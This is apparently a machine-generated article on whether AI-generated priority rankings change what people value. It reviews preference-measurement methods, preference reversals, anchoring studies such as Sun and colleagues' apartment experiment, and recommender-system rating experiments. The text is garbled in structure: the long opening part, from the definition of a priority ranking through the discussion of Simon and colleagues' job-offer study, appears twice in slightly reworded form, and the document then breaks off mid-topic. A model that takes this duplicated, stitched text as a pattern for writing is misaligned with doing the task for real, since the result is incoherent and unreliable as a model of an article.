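# How AI-Generated Priority Rankings Affect What People Value

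## What a priority ranking is and how preferences are measured

A priority ranking is an ordered list of tasks, goals or options in which the first item is the one to attend to first. People have long made these lists themselves, but many now paste a to-do list into an AI chat assistant and ask where to start. The resulting ranking can save them time, but it can also change how much they care about the items on the list. For example, someone who sees exercise ranked last may come to think that exercise matters less. Testing whether this happens, and how long it lasts, requires a way to measure what people prefer. The methods for doing so are older than AI assistants, and each has known faults.

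Take a person with four tasks: a tax form, exercise, a reply to a client and a book chapter. The names of the tasks don't determine an order, so the assistant needs at least one criterion to sort by. If it uses more than one, it also needs weights, which are each criterion's share of the overall score. Suppose it scores each task from 0 to 10 on urgency and on importance, multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds the results.

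| Task | Urgency | Importance | Equal weights | 0.7 urgency, 0.3 importance | 0.3 urgency, 0.7 importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax form | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Exercise | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Client reply | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Book chapter | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 7.9 |

With equal weights, the order is tax form, chapter, reply, exercise. With 0.7 on urgency and 0.3 on importance, it is tax form, reply, chapter, exercise. With those weights swapped, it is chapter, exercise, tax form, reply.

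No choice of weights can flip two of the pairs in this order, because the tax form outscores the reply on both criteria and the chapter outscores exercise on both. The order of the other four pairs depends on the weights. The tax form ranks above the chapter only when the weight on urgency is more than 5/11, or about 0.45. Equal weights, which look like the most neutral choice, are just above that threshold, so they put the tax form first. A person who receives only the finished list sees none of this. She also can't see where the scores came from, including who or what decided that the chapter deserves a 10.

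### Ways of asking

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person prefers. A chat assistant elicits preferences when it asks its user questions before ranking anything, and it runs into the same difficulties as a human interviewer.

The simplest procedure is a rating, in which the person gives each item a number, say from 0 to 10, without having to compare it with the others. Ratings are quick, and they give some information about how far apart items are, since a 9 and a 3 differ more than a 9 and an 8. But people use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 9, and someone who is fond of all her goals can give every one a 9, in which case the ratings don't rank them.

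Direct ranking removes that option because the person has to put the items in order. But the order doesn't show how much more the person values one item than the next. "Chapter, exercise, tax form, reply" looks the same whether the person prefers the chapter slightly or strongly, and someone who is indifferent between two items has to invent a preference. Long lists make this worse. Most people can name their top three out of twenty tasks, but many would struggle to justify ranking the eleventh above the twelfth.

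In paired comparison the person sees two items at a time and picks one. To turn the picks into a scale, researchers often use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a strength s, and the probability that the person picks i over j is

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose that over many weeks someone picks the tax form over the reply three times out of four, and the reply over exercise two times out of three. If exercise has a strength of 1, the reply must have a strength of 2, since 2/(2+1) is two thirds, and the tax form a strength of 6, since 6/(6+2) is three quarters. The formula then predicts that the tax form will win against exercise 6 times out of 7, even though nobody has asked about that pair. If she picks exercise half the time instead, no single scale of strength fits her choices, and she is probably using different criteria for different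 pairs. The method is also less practical for long lists, because the number of pairs grows from 6 for four tasks to 190 for twenty, and it can't assign a finite strength to an item that wins every comparison.

Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s, gets more information from each question. The person sees a small set of items and picks the best and the worst. With four tasks, the researcher learns from one answer how the person orders five of the six pairs, with only the order of the two middle items unknown. Over many sets, the researcher can score each item by the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst. These scores are relative, so a person who cares deeply about all four tasks and a person who cares about none of them can have identical scores.

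The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, also uses pairs, but the person says how many times as important one thing is as another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. She compares the criteria this way, then the tasks under each criterion. If she says that urgency counts twice as much as importance, importance three times as much as enjoyment, and urgency four times as much as enjoyment, her answers conflict, because the first two imply that urgency counts six times as much as enjoyment. The calculation spreads the conflict over all three answers and gives weights of roughly 0.56 for urgency, 0.32 for importance and 0.12 for enjoyment. Saaty added a consistency ratio to measure such conflicts, and these answers score about 0.02, well under the usual limit of 0.1. The ratio catches careless answers but not answers that all lean the same way. Critics also object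 that in the original version, adding a task can reverse the order of two tasks already on the list, because the scores under each criterion have to add up to one.

Multi-attribute value theory is the most explicit of these methods, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave it its standard form in 1976. An analyst first draws a value function for each attribute, which is a curve that turns the levels of that attribute into values from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best. The analyst then finds the weights, commonly by asking how much of one attribute the person would give up for more of another. The overall value of an option a is the weighted sum

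v(a) = w₁v₁(a₁) + w₂v₂(a₂) + … + wₙvₙ(aₙ)

The to-do list used this formula without the curves. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) gives the two conditions for using a plain sum. Preferences over some attributes must not depend on the levels of the rest, and the size of a preference difference on one attribute must not depend on the levels of the others. A to-do list can easily break the second condition, since importance may matter a lot when a task is due in an hour and very little when it is due next year.

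Weights in this theory also depend on the range of levels available. "Rent matters more than the commute" has no definite meaning until one knows whether the rents differ by 20 euros or by 800. The weights also depend on how the analyst divides up the criteria. Sun and colleagues cite 2007 work by Jacobi and Hobbs on splitting bias, in which an attribute's total weight goes up when an analyst breaks it into several, apparently because people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Software that gives every criterion an equal share would produce the same result by arithmetic alone. For example, urgent tasks would move up the list if "urgency" were replaced with two criteria, "deadline" and "someone is waiting".

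### Preferences formed while answering

All these methods rest on the assumption that equivalent ways of asking will produce the same order, which decision theorists call procedure invariance. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews more than two decades of experiments in which this assumption failed.

The best known of these experiments took place on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. In one typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average. Each player first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The players chose the two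 bets about equally often, but they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the long shot, so their choices and their prices indicated opposite preferences.

Reversals happen partly because a price is a sum of money, so asking for one draws attention to the sums of money in the bet. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by replacing some of the cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals fell substantially, from 41% to 24%, but remained common.

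Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Asked to choose, 67% of people took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive, a procedure known as matching. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People give more weight to the criterion they consider most important when choosing than when matching. Slovic counts rating scales as a form of matching, and putting tasks in order is closer to choosing. By that reasoning, a person who ranks her tasks should give more weight to her most important criterion than if she rated each task out of ten, even when no AI system is involved.

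The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran a series of experiments in 1979 to discredit the finding. They offered incentives, controlled for order, and used economists as experimenters in case people behaved oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later teams eliminated them in markets where people faced the same decision repeatedly, received feedback and lost heavily when they were inconsistent. Someone planning her week has little of that repetition, feedback or penalty. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2022) reported that people's risk preferences also reverse depending on how they are asked.

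Slovic concluded that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, and the way the question is asked can influence it. He made the claim about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, and did not deny that people have settled tastes. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic did not see construction as a fault to eliminate, and urged the designers of environmental policy surveys to behave "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value". The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a difficulty in medicine, where a doctor who informs a patient and frames the options helps form the patient's preferences, and has to do so knowingly and without taking over. An AI assistant that ranks someone's goals is in much the same position, usually with less time and less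 knowledge of the person.

### The pull of a starting point

A number that a person sees just before answering a question can shift the answer towards it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, called this anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. The gap between the estimates was a little over a third of the gap between the starting numbers. Paying participants for accuracy did not change the effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the given number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

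Later research supports the anchoring effect in general, but gives less support for random anchors such as the number on a wheel. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect was still large after a correction for publication bias, but it was smaller or absent when the anchor was random. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, reports that anchors had less effect when they carried less information about the answer, and less effect on people who felt they knew the subject. For valuations, which have no true answer, the effect is smaller than early studies suggested. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, and found a moderate effect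 that was stronger when the anchor was not random. The large meta-analysis links financial incentives to weaker anchoring, while the other two papers report little or no difference.

This evidence suggests that an AI system's score for a task would influence people more than a number from a wheel, because the score is not random. But this also makes the influence harder to interpret. A person who moves towards an informative number may simply be learning from it, and research on the ratings that recommender systems show to their users has had to separate such learning from the influence of the number itself.

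Sun and colleagues asked whether an analyst's own questions can act as an anchor. Their 320 participants, from six European countries, imagined renting one of several apartments that differed only in monthly rent (700 to 1,500 euros) and distance from work (5 to 20 kilometres). The researchers first set the weights of rent and distance to 0.5 each. To do this, they asked each participant to compare an apartment with the lowest rent and longest commute to one with the highest rent and shortest commute. If she preferred one, they had her narrow the range of rents or distances until she liked both equally. She then adjusted a third, middling apartment until she liked all three equally.

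The researchers next drew the value functions using a common technique called midvalue splitting. For rent, the analyst looks for the midpoint in value, the rent x at which a drop from 1,500 euros to x is worth as much as a drop from x to 700. That rent gets a value of 0.5, and repeating the question within each half gives the rents valued at 0.25 and 0.75. Somebody has to propose the first x, and the researchers varied the proposals that participants saw. One group saw low proposals (860 and then 1,020 euros), and another saw high ones (1,340 and then 1,180). Two groups saw one low and one high figure, in opposite orders, and a fifth group saw none. Everyone then named their own midpoint.

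With the range scaled from 0 to 1, the average midpoint for rent was 0.42 after the low figures and 0.49 after the high ones, a difference of about 56 euros, or 0.59 standard deviations. For the commute, the averages were 0.40 and 0.45, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. People in both groups had said minutes earlier that the three apartments were equally good, but these modest shifts changed how often the third apartment ranked first. The first two apartments have a value of 0.5 whatever the shape of the curves, so the third ranks first whenever its calculated value is above 0.5. This happened for 51% of people with the curves from the low group and 82% with the curves from the high group.

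The anchor doesn't explain all of that. Among people who saw no starting figure, the third apartment still came first 63% of the time, so the two ways of asking gave conflicting results even without an anchor, much as choices and prices did in the casino. The evidence for the commute is weaker. The overall comparison of the five groups narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.053), and the groups that saw both a low and a high figure came out at 0.39 and 0.40, no higher than the low group, although the theory predicted they would fall between the low and high groups. The researchers also excluded 84 of the 440 people they recruited because they gave midpoints outside the range or three identical midpoints. These errors suggest that the task is hard, and people who find a question hard may be more willing to accept the questioner's number.

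The result matters for ranking systems because the procedure's consistency check did not detect the shift. The check tests whether one person's midpoints fit together, and they can fit perfectly even when the whole curve has moved. The shift shows up only when groups are compared.

### Four things that can change

When someone gives a different answer after seeing a ranking, up to four different things may have changed, and each needs its own evidence.

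The smallest change a ranking can make is to the answer a person gives. For example, she might rate replying to a client 8 after seeing it ranked second, when she would otherwise have rated it 6. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning people to see different rankings, asking them all the same question and comparing their answers. Sun and colleagues used this design with starting figures instead of rankings. They randomly assigned people to see low figures, high figures, one of each or none, and compared the midpoints that people named. But a person's answer can change without a change in what she values, because she is being polite to the system, is guessing at the correct response or has a new idea of what an 8 means.

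A change in the order of a person's list doesn't establish that her weights have changed, because a change in her scores can produce the same order. Suppose a person used to give urgency and importance equal weight, with the scores in the table, and now puts her tasks in the order tax form, reply, chapter, exercise. She may have raised the weight on urgency above 6/11, or about 0.55. Or she may have kept equal weights and raised the reply's importance score from 4 to 5.5. To tell these apart, a researcher has to ask about the weights separately, or infer them from her judgements on many tasks that vary in both urgency and importance.

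A shift in someone's answers counts as a change in valuation, meaning how much the chapter or the exercise matters to them, only if it lasts after they answer. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) tracked weights and valuations separately over time. They asked 28 undergraduates how desirable various features of a job were, such as a private office or a long commute, and how much weight each dimension deserved from 0 to 8. The students then chose between two closely matched job offers and answered the questions again, first immediately and then a week later. Although nobody gave them a ranking or advice, their ratings moved in favour of the offer they chose. A composite score of support for that offer rose from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 just after it, then fell to 0.10 a week later. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs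 of offers, the shift disappeared within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups.

Simon and colleagues take their results to show that constructed preferences fade. The desirability data mostly support this, but the weight data support it less well. On the dimensions where the chosen offer was worse, the average weight fell from 5.7 to 4.57 at the time of the choice and was still only 4.75 a week later. With 28 people, I would not draw a firm conclusion about the weights either way.

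## What a priority ranking is and how preferences are measured

A priority ranking is a list of tasks, goals or options ordered by which should be attended to first. Many people now get one from an AI system by pasting a to-do list into a chat assistant and asking where to start. The ranking can save them time, but it may also change how much they care about the things on the list. Someone who sees exercise ranked last, for example, may come to think that exercise matters less. Experiments can test whether this happens and how long it lasts, but they need a way to measure what a person prefers. The methods for measuring preferences are older than AI assistants, and each has known faults.

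A person might ask an AI assistant to rank four tasks: a tax form, exercise, a reply to a client and a book chapter. The names of the tasks don't determine an order, so the assistant needs at least one criterion to sort by. If it uses more than one, it also needs weights, which set each criterion's share of the overall score. For example, it might score each task from 0 to 10 on urgency and on importance, multiply each score by its weight and add the results.

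| Task | Urgency | Importance | Equal weights | 0.7 urgency, 0.3 importance | 0.3 urgency, 0.7 importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax form | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Exercise | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Client reply | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Book chapter | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 7.9 |

Equal weights give the order tax form, chapter, reply, exercise. Weighting urgency at 0.7 and importance at 0.3 changes the order to tax form, reply, chapter, exercise. Swapping those two weights gives chapter, exercise, tax form, reply.

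Part of this order does not depend on the weights. The tax form outscores the reply on both criteria, and the chapter outscores exercise on both, so no choice of weights can reverse either pair. The other four pairs do depend on them. The tax form ranks above the chapter only when the weight on urgency exceeds 5/11, or about 0.45. Equal weights, which look like the most neutral choice, are just above that threshold, so they put the tax form ahead. A person who receives only the finished list can't see how the weights affected the order or where the scores came from, including who or what decided that the chapter deserves a 10.

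### Ways of asking

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person prefers. A chat assistant that asks its user questions before ranking anything is eliciting preferences, and it faces the same difficulties as a human interviewer.

The simplest procedure is a rating, in which a person gives each item a number, say from 0 to 10, without having to compare it with the others. Ratings are quick and give some information about how much more the person values one item than another, since a 9 and a 3 are further apart than a 9 and an 8. But people use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 9. Someone who values all her goals highly can also give every one a 9, which leaves no way to rank them.

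Direct ranking requires a person to put items in order, so they can't rate them all as equally important. But the order doesn't show how strongly they prefer one item to another. The ranking "chapter, exercise, tax form, reply" is the same whether the person slightly or strongly prefers the chapter to exercise. A person who is indifferent between two items still has to rank one higher, which records a preference they don't have. Long lists make this worse. Most people can name their top three out of twenty tasks, but many would struggle to justify placing one task eleventh and another twelfth.

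In paired comparison the person sees two items at a time and picks one. To turn the picks into a scale, researchers often use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a strength s, and the probability that the person picks i over j is

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose that over many weeks someone picks the tax form over the reply three times out of four, and the reply over exercise two times out of three. If exercise has a strength of 1, the reply must have a strength of 2, since 2/(2+1) is two thirds, and the tax form a strength of 6, since 6/(6+2) is three quarters. The formula then predicts that she will pick the tax form over exercise 6 times out of 7, even though nobody has asked her about that pair. If she instead picks exercise half the time, no single scale of strength describes her choices, and she is probably using different criteria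 for different pairs. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 6 for four tasks to 190 for twenty, and a task that wins every comparison has no finite strength.

Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s, gets more information from each question. The person sees a small set of items and picks the best and the worst. With four tasks, one answer shows which task the person prefers in five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the two middle tasks unknown. Over many sets, the researcher can score each item by the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst. These scores are relative, so a person who cares deeply about all four tasks and a person who cares about none of them can have identical scores.

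The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, also works by pairs, but the person states how many times as important one thing is as another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. She compares the criteria this way, then the tasks under each criterion. If she says that urgency counts twice as much as importance, importance three times as much as enjoyment, and urgency four times as much as enjoyment, her answers conflict, because the first two imply that urgency counts six times as much as enjoyment. The calculation spreads the conflict over all three answers and gives weights of roughly 0.56 for urgency, 0.32 for importance and 0.12 for enjoyment. Saaty added a consistency ratio to measure such conflicts. The usual limit is 0.1, and these answers are well within it at about 0.02. The ratio can help catch careless answers, but not answers that are all biased in the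 same direction. Critics also object that in the original version, adding a task can swap the order of two tasks already on the list, because the scores under each criterion have to add up to one.

Multi-attribute value theory is the most explicit of these methods, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave it its standard form in 1976. An analyst first draws a value function for each attribute, which is a curve that turns the levels of that attribute into values from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best. The analyst then finds the weights, commonly by asking how much of one attribute the person would give up for more of another. The overall value of an option a is the weighted sum

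v(a) = w₁v₁(a₁) + w₂v₂(a₂) + … + wₙvₙ(aₙ)

The to-do list used this formula without the curves. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) gives the two conditions for using a plain sum. Preferences over some attributes must not depend on the levels of the rest, and the size of a preference difference on one attribute must not depend on the levels of the others. A to-do list can easily break the second condition, since importance may matter a lot when a task is due in an hour and very little when it is due next year.

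Weights in this theory also depend on the range of levels on offer. "Rent matters more than the commute" has no definite meaning until one knows whether the rents differ by 20 euros or by 800. The weights also depend on how the analyst divides up the criteria. Sun and colleagues cite 2007 work by Jacobi and Hobbs on splitting bias, in which an attribute's total weight goes up when an analyst breaks it into several, apparently because people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Software that gives every criterion an equal share would produce the same result by arithmetic alone, so splitting "urgency" into "deadline" and "someone is waiting" would move urgent tasks up the list.

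### Preferences formed while answering

All these methods assume that equivalent ways of asking will produce the same order, an assumption decision theorists call procedure invariance. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed more than two decades of experiments in which this assumption failed.

The best known of these experiments took place on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average. Each player first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. The players chose the two bets about equally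 often, yet they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked for more money for the long shot, so their prices implied the opposite preference from their choices.

These reversals happen partly because a price is a sum of money, so asking people for a price draws their attention to the sums of money in the bet. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by replacing some of the cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, a large drop that still left many reversals.

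Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive, which is called matching. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People give their most important criterion more weight when choosing than when matching. Slovic counts rating scales as a form of matching, and putting tasks in order is closer to choosing. By that reasoning, a person should give her most important criterion more weight when she ranks her tasks than when she rates each one out of ten, even if no AI system is involved.

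In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran a careful series of experiments to discredit the finding. They used incentives, controlled for order, and put economists in charge in case people behaved oddly around psychologists. The reversals persisted. Later teams eliminated them in markets where people faced the same decision repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Someone planning her week rarely decides under those conditions. *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2022) reported that people's risk preferences also reverse depending on the method used to measure them.

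Slovic concluded that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, and it can be influenced by how the question is asked. His claim was about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so people may still have settled preferences about other things. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic accepted that preferences are constructed, and urged the designers of surveys on environmental policy to behave "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value". The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a difficulty with this in medicine, where a doctor who informs a patient and frames the options is helping to form the patient's preferences, and has to do so knowingly and without taking over. An AI assistant that ranks someone's goals is in much the same position as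 that doctor, usually with less knowledge of the person.

### The pull of a starting point

Seeing a number just before answering a question can shift a person's answer towards that number. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, called this anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. This 20-point difference was a little over a third of the 55-point gap between the starting numbers. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the given number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

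Later research supports the anchoring effect in general, but less so for random anchors like the wheel. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect is still large after a correction for publication bias, but it is reduced or absent when the number is random. Similarly, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that anchors had less influence when they carried less information about the answer and when people felt they knew the subject. For valuations, where no true answer exists, the effect is smaller than the early studies suggested. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, and found a moderate effect that was stronger when the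 anchor was not random. The evidence conflicts on whether financial incentives weaken anchoring. The large meta-analysis links incentives to weaker anchoring, while the preregistered experiment and the work on valuations found little or no difference.

An AI system's score for a task is not random, so one would expect it to influence people more than a number from a wheel does. But this also makes the influence harder to interpret, because a person who moves towards an informative score may simply be learning from it. Research on the ratings that recommender systems show their users has the same problem.

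Sun and colleagues tested whether an analyst's questions can act as an anchor. Their 320 participants, from six European countries, imagined renting one of several apartments that differed only in monthly rent, from 700 to 1,500 euros, and distance from work, from 5 to 20 kilometres. To give rent and distance equal weights of 0.5, the researchers first asked each participant to compare an apartment with the best rent and the worst commute against one with the worst rent and the best commute. Participants who preferred one narrowed the range of rents or distances until they liked both apartments equally. Each participant then adjusted a third, middling apartment until they liked all three equally.

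The researchers then drew the value functions using a common technique called midvalue splitting. For rent, the analyst looks for the midpoint in value, the rent x at which a drop from 1,500 euros to x is worth as much as a drop from x to 700. That rent gets a value of 0.5, and repeating the process within each half gives the points for 0.25 and 0.75. Five groups of participants were shown different proposals for x before naming their own midpoint. One group saw low proposals, 860 and then 1,020 euros, and another saw high ones, 1,340 and then 1,180. Two groups saw one low and one high figure, in either order, and the fifth saw no proposals.

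On a range scaled from 0 to 1, the average midpoint for rent was 0.42 after the low figures and 0.49 after the high ones, a difference of about 56 euros, or 0.59 standard deviations. For the commute, the averages were 0.40 and 0.45, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. These shifts are modest, but they changed how often the third apartment ranked first. The first two apartments keep a value of 0.5 whatever shape the curves take, so the third comes first whenever its calculated value is above 0.5. That happened for 51% of people with the curves from the low group and 82% with the curves from the high group. Yet people in both groups had told the researchers minutes earlier that the three apartments were equally good.

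The anchor explains only part of that, because the third apartment still came first 63% of the time among people who saw no starting figure. The two ways of asking therefore disagreed even without an anchor, as choices and prices did in the casino. The evidence for the commute is weaker. The overall comparison of the five groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The groups that saw both a low and a high figure came out at 0.39 and 0.40, no higher than the low group, although the theory predicted they would fall between the low and high groups. The researchers also excluded 84 of the 440 people they recruited for giving midpoints outside the range or three identical midpoints. The task is evidently hard, and people who find a question hard may be more willing to accept the questioner's number.

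Midvalue splitting includes a consistency check, but the check did not remove the bias. It tests whether one person's midpoints are consistent with each other, and they can be perfectly consistent even when the whole curve has shifted. Only a comparison between groups shows the shift.

### Four things that can change

When someone gives a different answer after seeing a ranking, up to four different things may have changed, and each needs its own evidence.

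The smallest of these changes is a change in the answer itself. For example, a person might rate the client reply 8 after seeing it in second place, when she would otherwise have rated it 6. To show this, a researcher can randomly assign people to different rankings, ask them all the same question and compare their answers. Sun and colleagues did the equivalent with their starting figures. But people can also answer differently because they are being polite to the system, guessing at the correct response, or working from a new idea of what an 8 means.

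A change in the order of a person's list doesn't establish that her weights have changed. Suppose a person used to give urgency and importance equal weight, with the scores in the table, and now puts her tasks in the order tax form, reply, chapter, exercise. She may have raised the weight on urgency above 6/11, or about 0.55. Or she may have kept equal weights and raised the reply's importance score from 4 to 5.5, which produces the same order. To tell these apart, a researcher has to ask about the weights separately, or collect judgements on many tasks that vary in urgency and importance and work out the weights from those.

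A change in valuation, meaning how much the chapter or the exercise matters to the person, has to last beyond the moment of answering. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) measured weights and valuations separately and followed both over time. They asked 28 undergraduates how desirable various job features were, such as a private office or a long commute, and how much weight each dimension deserved from 0 to 8. The students then chose between two closely matched job offers and answered the questions again, first immediately and then a week later. Nobody gave them a ranking or any advice, but their ratings still moved in favour of the offer they chose. A composite score of support for that offer rose from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 at the choice, then fell to 0.10 after a week. In another experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of offers,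 the shift disappeared within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups.

On the dimensions where the chosen offer was worse, the average weight fell from 5.7 to 4.57 at the choice and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later. Simon and colleagues take their results to show that constructed preferences fade. The desirability data mostly support this, but the question is still open for weights, given the sample of 28 people.

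Making a choice changes people's ratings even without outside help, so a study of AI rankings needs a comparison group that makes the same decision unaided. It also needs to measure preferences again later, with the ranking out of sight and ideally by a different method. A change that fades once the influence is gone is a temporary shift. Preference drift is a change that builds up or persists over repeated use of a system. Detecting it takes repeated measurement, and a single session can't rule it out. Simon and colleagues expected effects to last longer when the features are new to the person or when she keeps returning to the decision after making it. To-do lists may meet the second condition, since people return to them every morning.

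What people later do may not match what they value. A person may do the tax form first because it is at the top of the screen, even though the chapter matters to her as much as it ever did. She may also come to value the chapter more and still not write it. Evidence about action has to record what people did and compare it with what others did when given a different order or none. The record should continue after the list disappears, because while the list is in view, someone who has changed her mind and someone who is just following instructions will do the same things in the same order.

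## Predicted ratings shown before people judge

A recommender system predicts how much a person will like something she hasn't tried, usually from her own earlier ratings and those of other people. Many websites show her the prediction as a number of stars and ask for her own rating afterwards. This is simpler than an AI-made task list because the system gives one number about one item. Researchers have studied it for more than twenty years and have consistently found that people's ratings move towards the number shown. It is less clear whether their tastes change too, or whether following the number is a mistake.

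The best-known evidence comes from three laboratory studies by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), reported in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* An earlier version of the paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives the figures in detail. It appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on human decision making in recommender systems, edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl (2011).

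The team was following up *Is seeing believing?* (2003), in which Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films they had already rated. When users saw no prediction, they were fairly consistent, and lecture slides from the University of Michigan put the agreement with their earlier ratings at 60%. For other films, the researchers showed a "prediction" that was really the user's old rating raised or lowered by one point, and the new ratings tended to move in the same direction. Users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, but they were recalling films from some time ago, and someone who only faintly remembers a film has good reason to consult a number. Adomavicius and his co-authors wanted to know whether a number could also shift people's ratings of something they had just watched.

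### Television episodes and jokes

In the first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and then rated it from 1 to 5 stars, in half-star steps. A control group of 29 saw no prediction. Each of the others saw a rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, described as a recommender system's prediction of what they would give the show. The researchers had made up both numbers.

People shown a predicted rating of 4.5 stars before watching the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, those shown 1.5 gave it 2.78, and the control group gave it 3.22. The high and low groups differed by 0.70 stars, which is 0.71 standard deviations and a little under a quarter of the three-star difference between the predictions. Only the low group's average differed significantly from the control group's.

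Some people saw the number only after the episode, just before rating it. If a low number reduces ratings by making the episode less enjoyable to watch, it should have less effect when shown afterward. The gap in these groups was 0.55 stars, not significantly smaller than when people saw the number before watching. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that the number probably affects people while they are deciding on a rating.

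The researchers also told some groups that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. In those groups, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer significant. The researchers took this to mean that people respond to how reliable the source seems and not only to the number. They report this weaker effect as 0.16 standard deviations, although their averages imply about 0.27.

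Both conclusions are uncertain because each group had only about 30 people. The claim about reliability depends on a real difference between the gaps of 0.25 and 0.70 stars, and the paper reports no test of that difference. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the difference is 0.45 stars with a standard error of about 0.35, so chance could easily explain it. The timing comparison has a similar margin of error, so a study of this size could have missed an effect even if a number shown before viewing had much more influence than one shown afterwards.

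The second study used real predictions. Its 197 participants rated shows they knew, and an algorithm used those ratings to find a show that each person had not seen and would probably rate between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. Each participant then saw the true prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction, and watched at least 20 minutes of an episode. Since people watched different shows, the researchers measured how far each rating was from the true prediction. Ratings were 0.40 stars above it in the high group and 0.12 below it in the low group. They were almost identical in the true-prediction and no-prediction groups, at 0.13 and 0.14 above. The high and low groups clearly differed from each other, but neither differed significantly from the true-prediction group.

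About half of these people happened to watch the same comedy. Among them, the high prediction affected ratings more than the low one, the opposite of the first study's result. Whether raising or lowering a prediction has more effect may therefore depend on the show.

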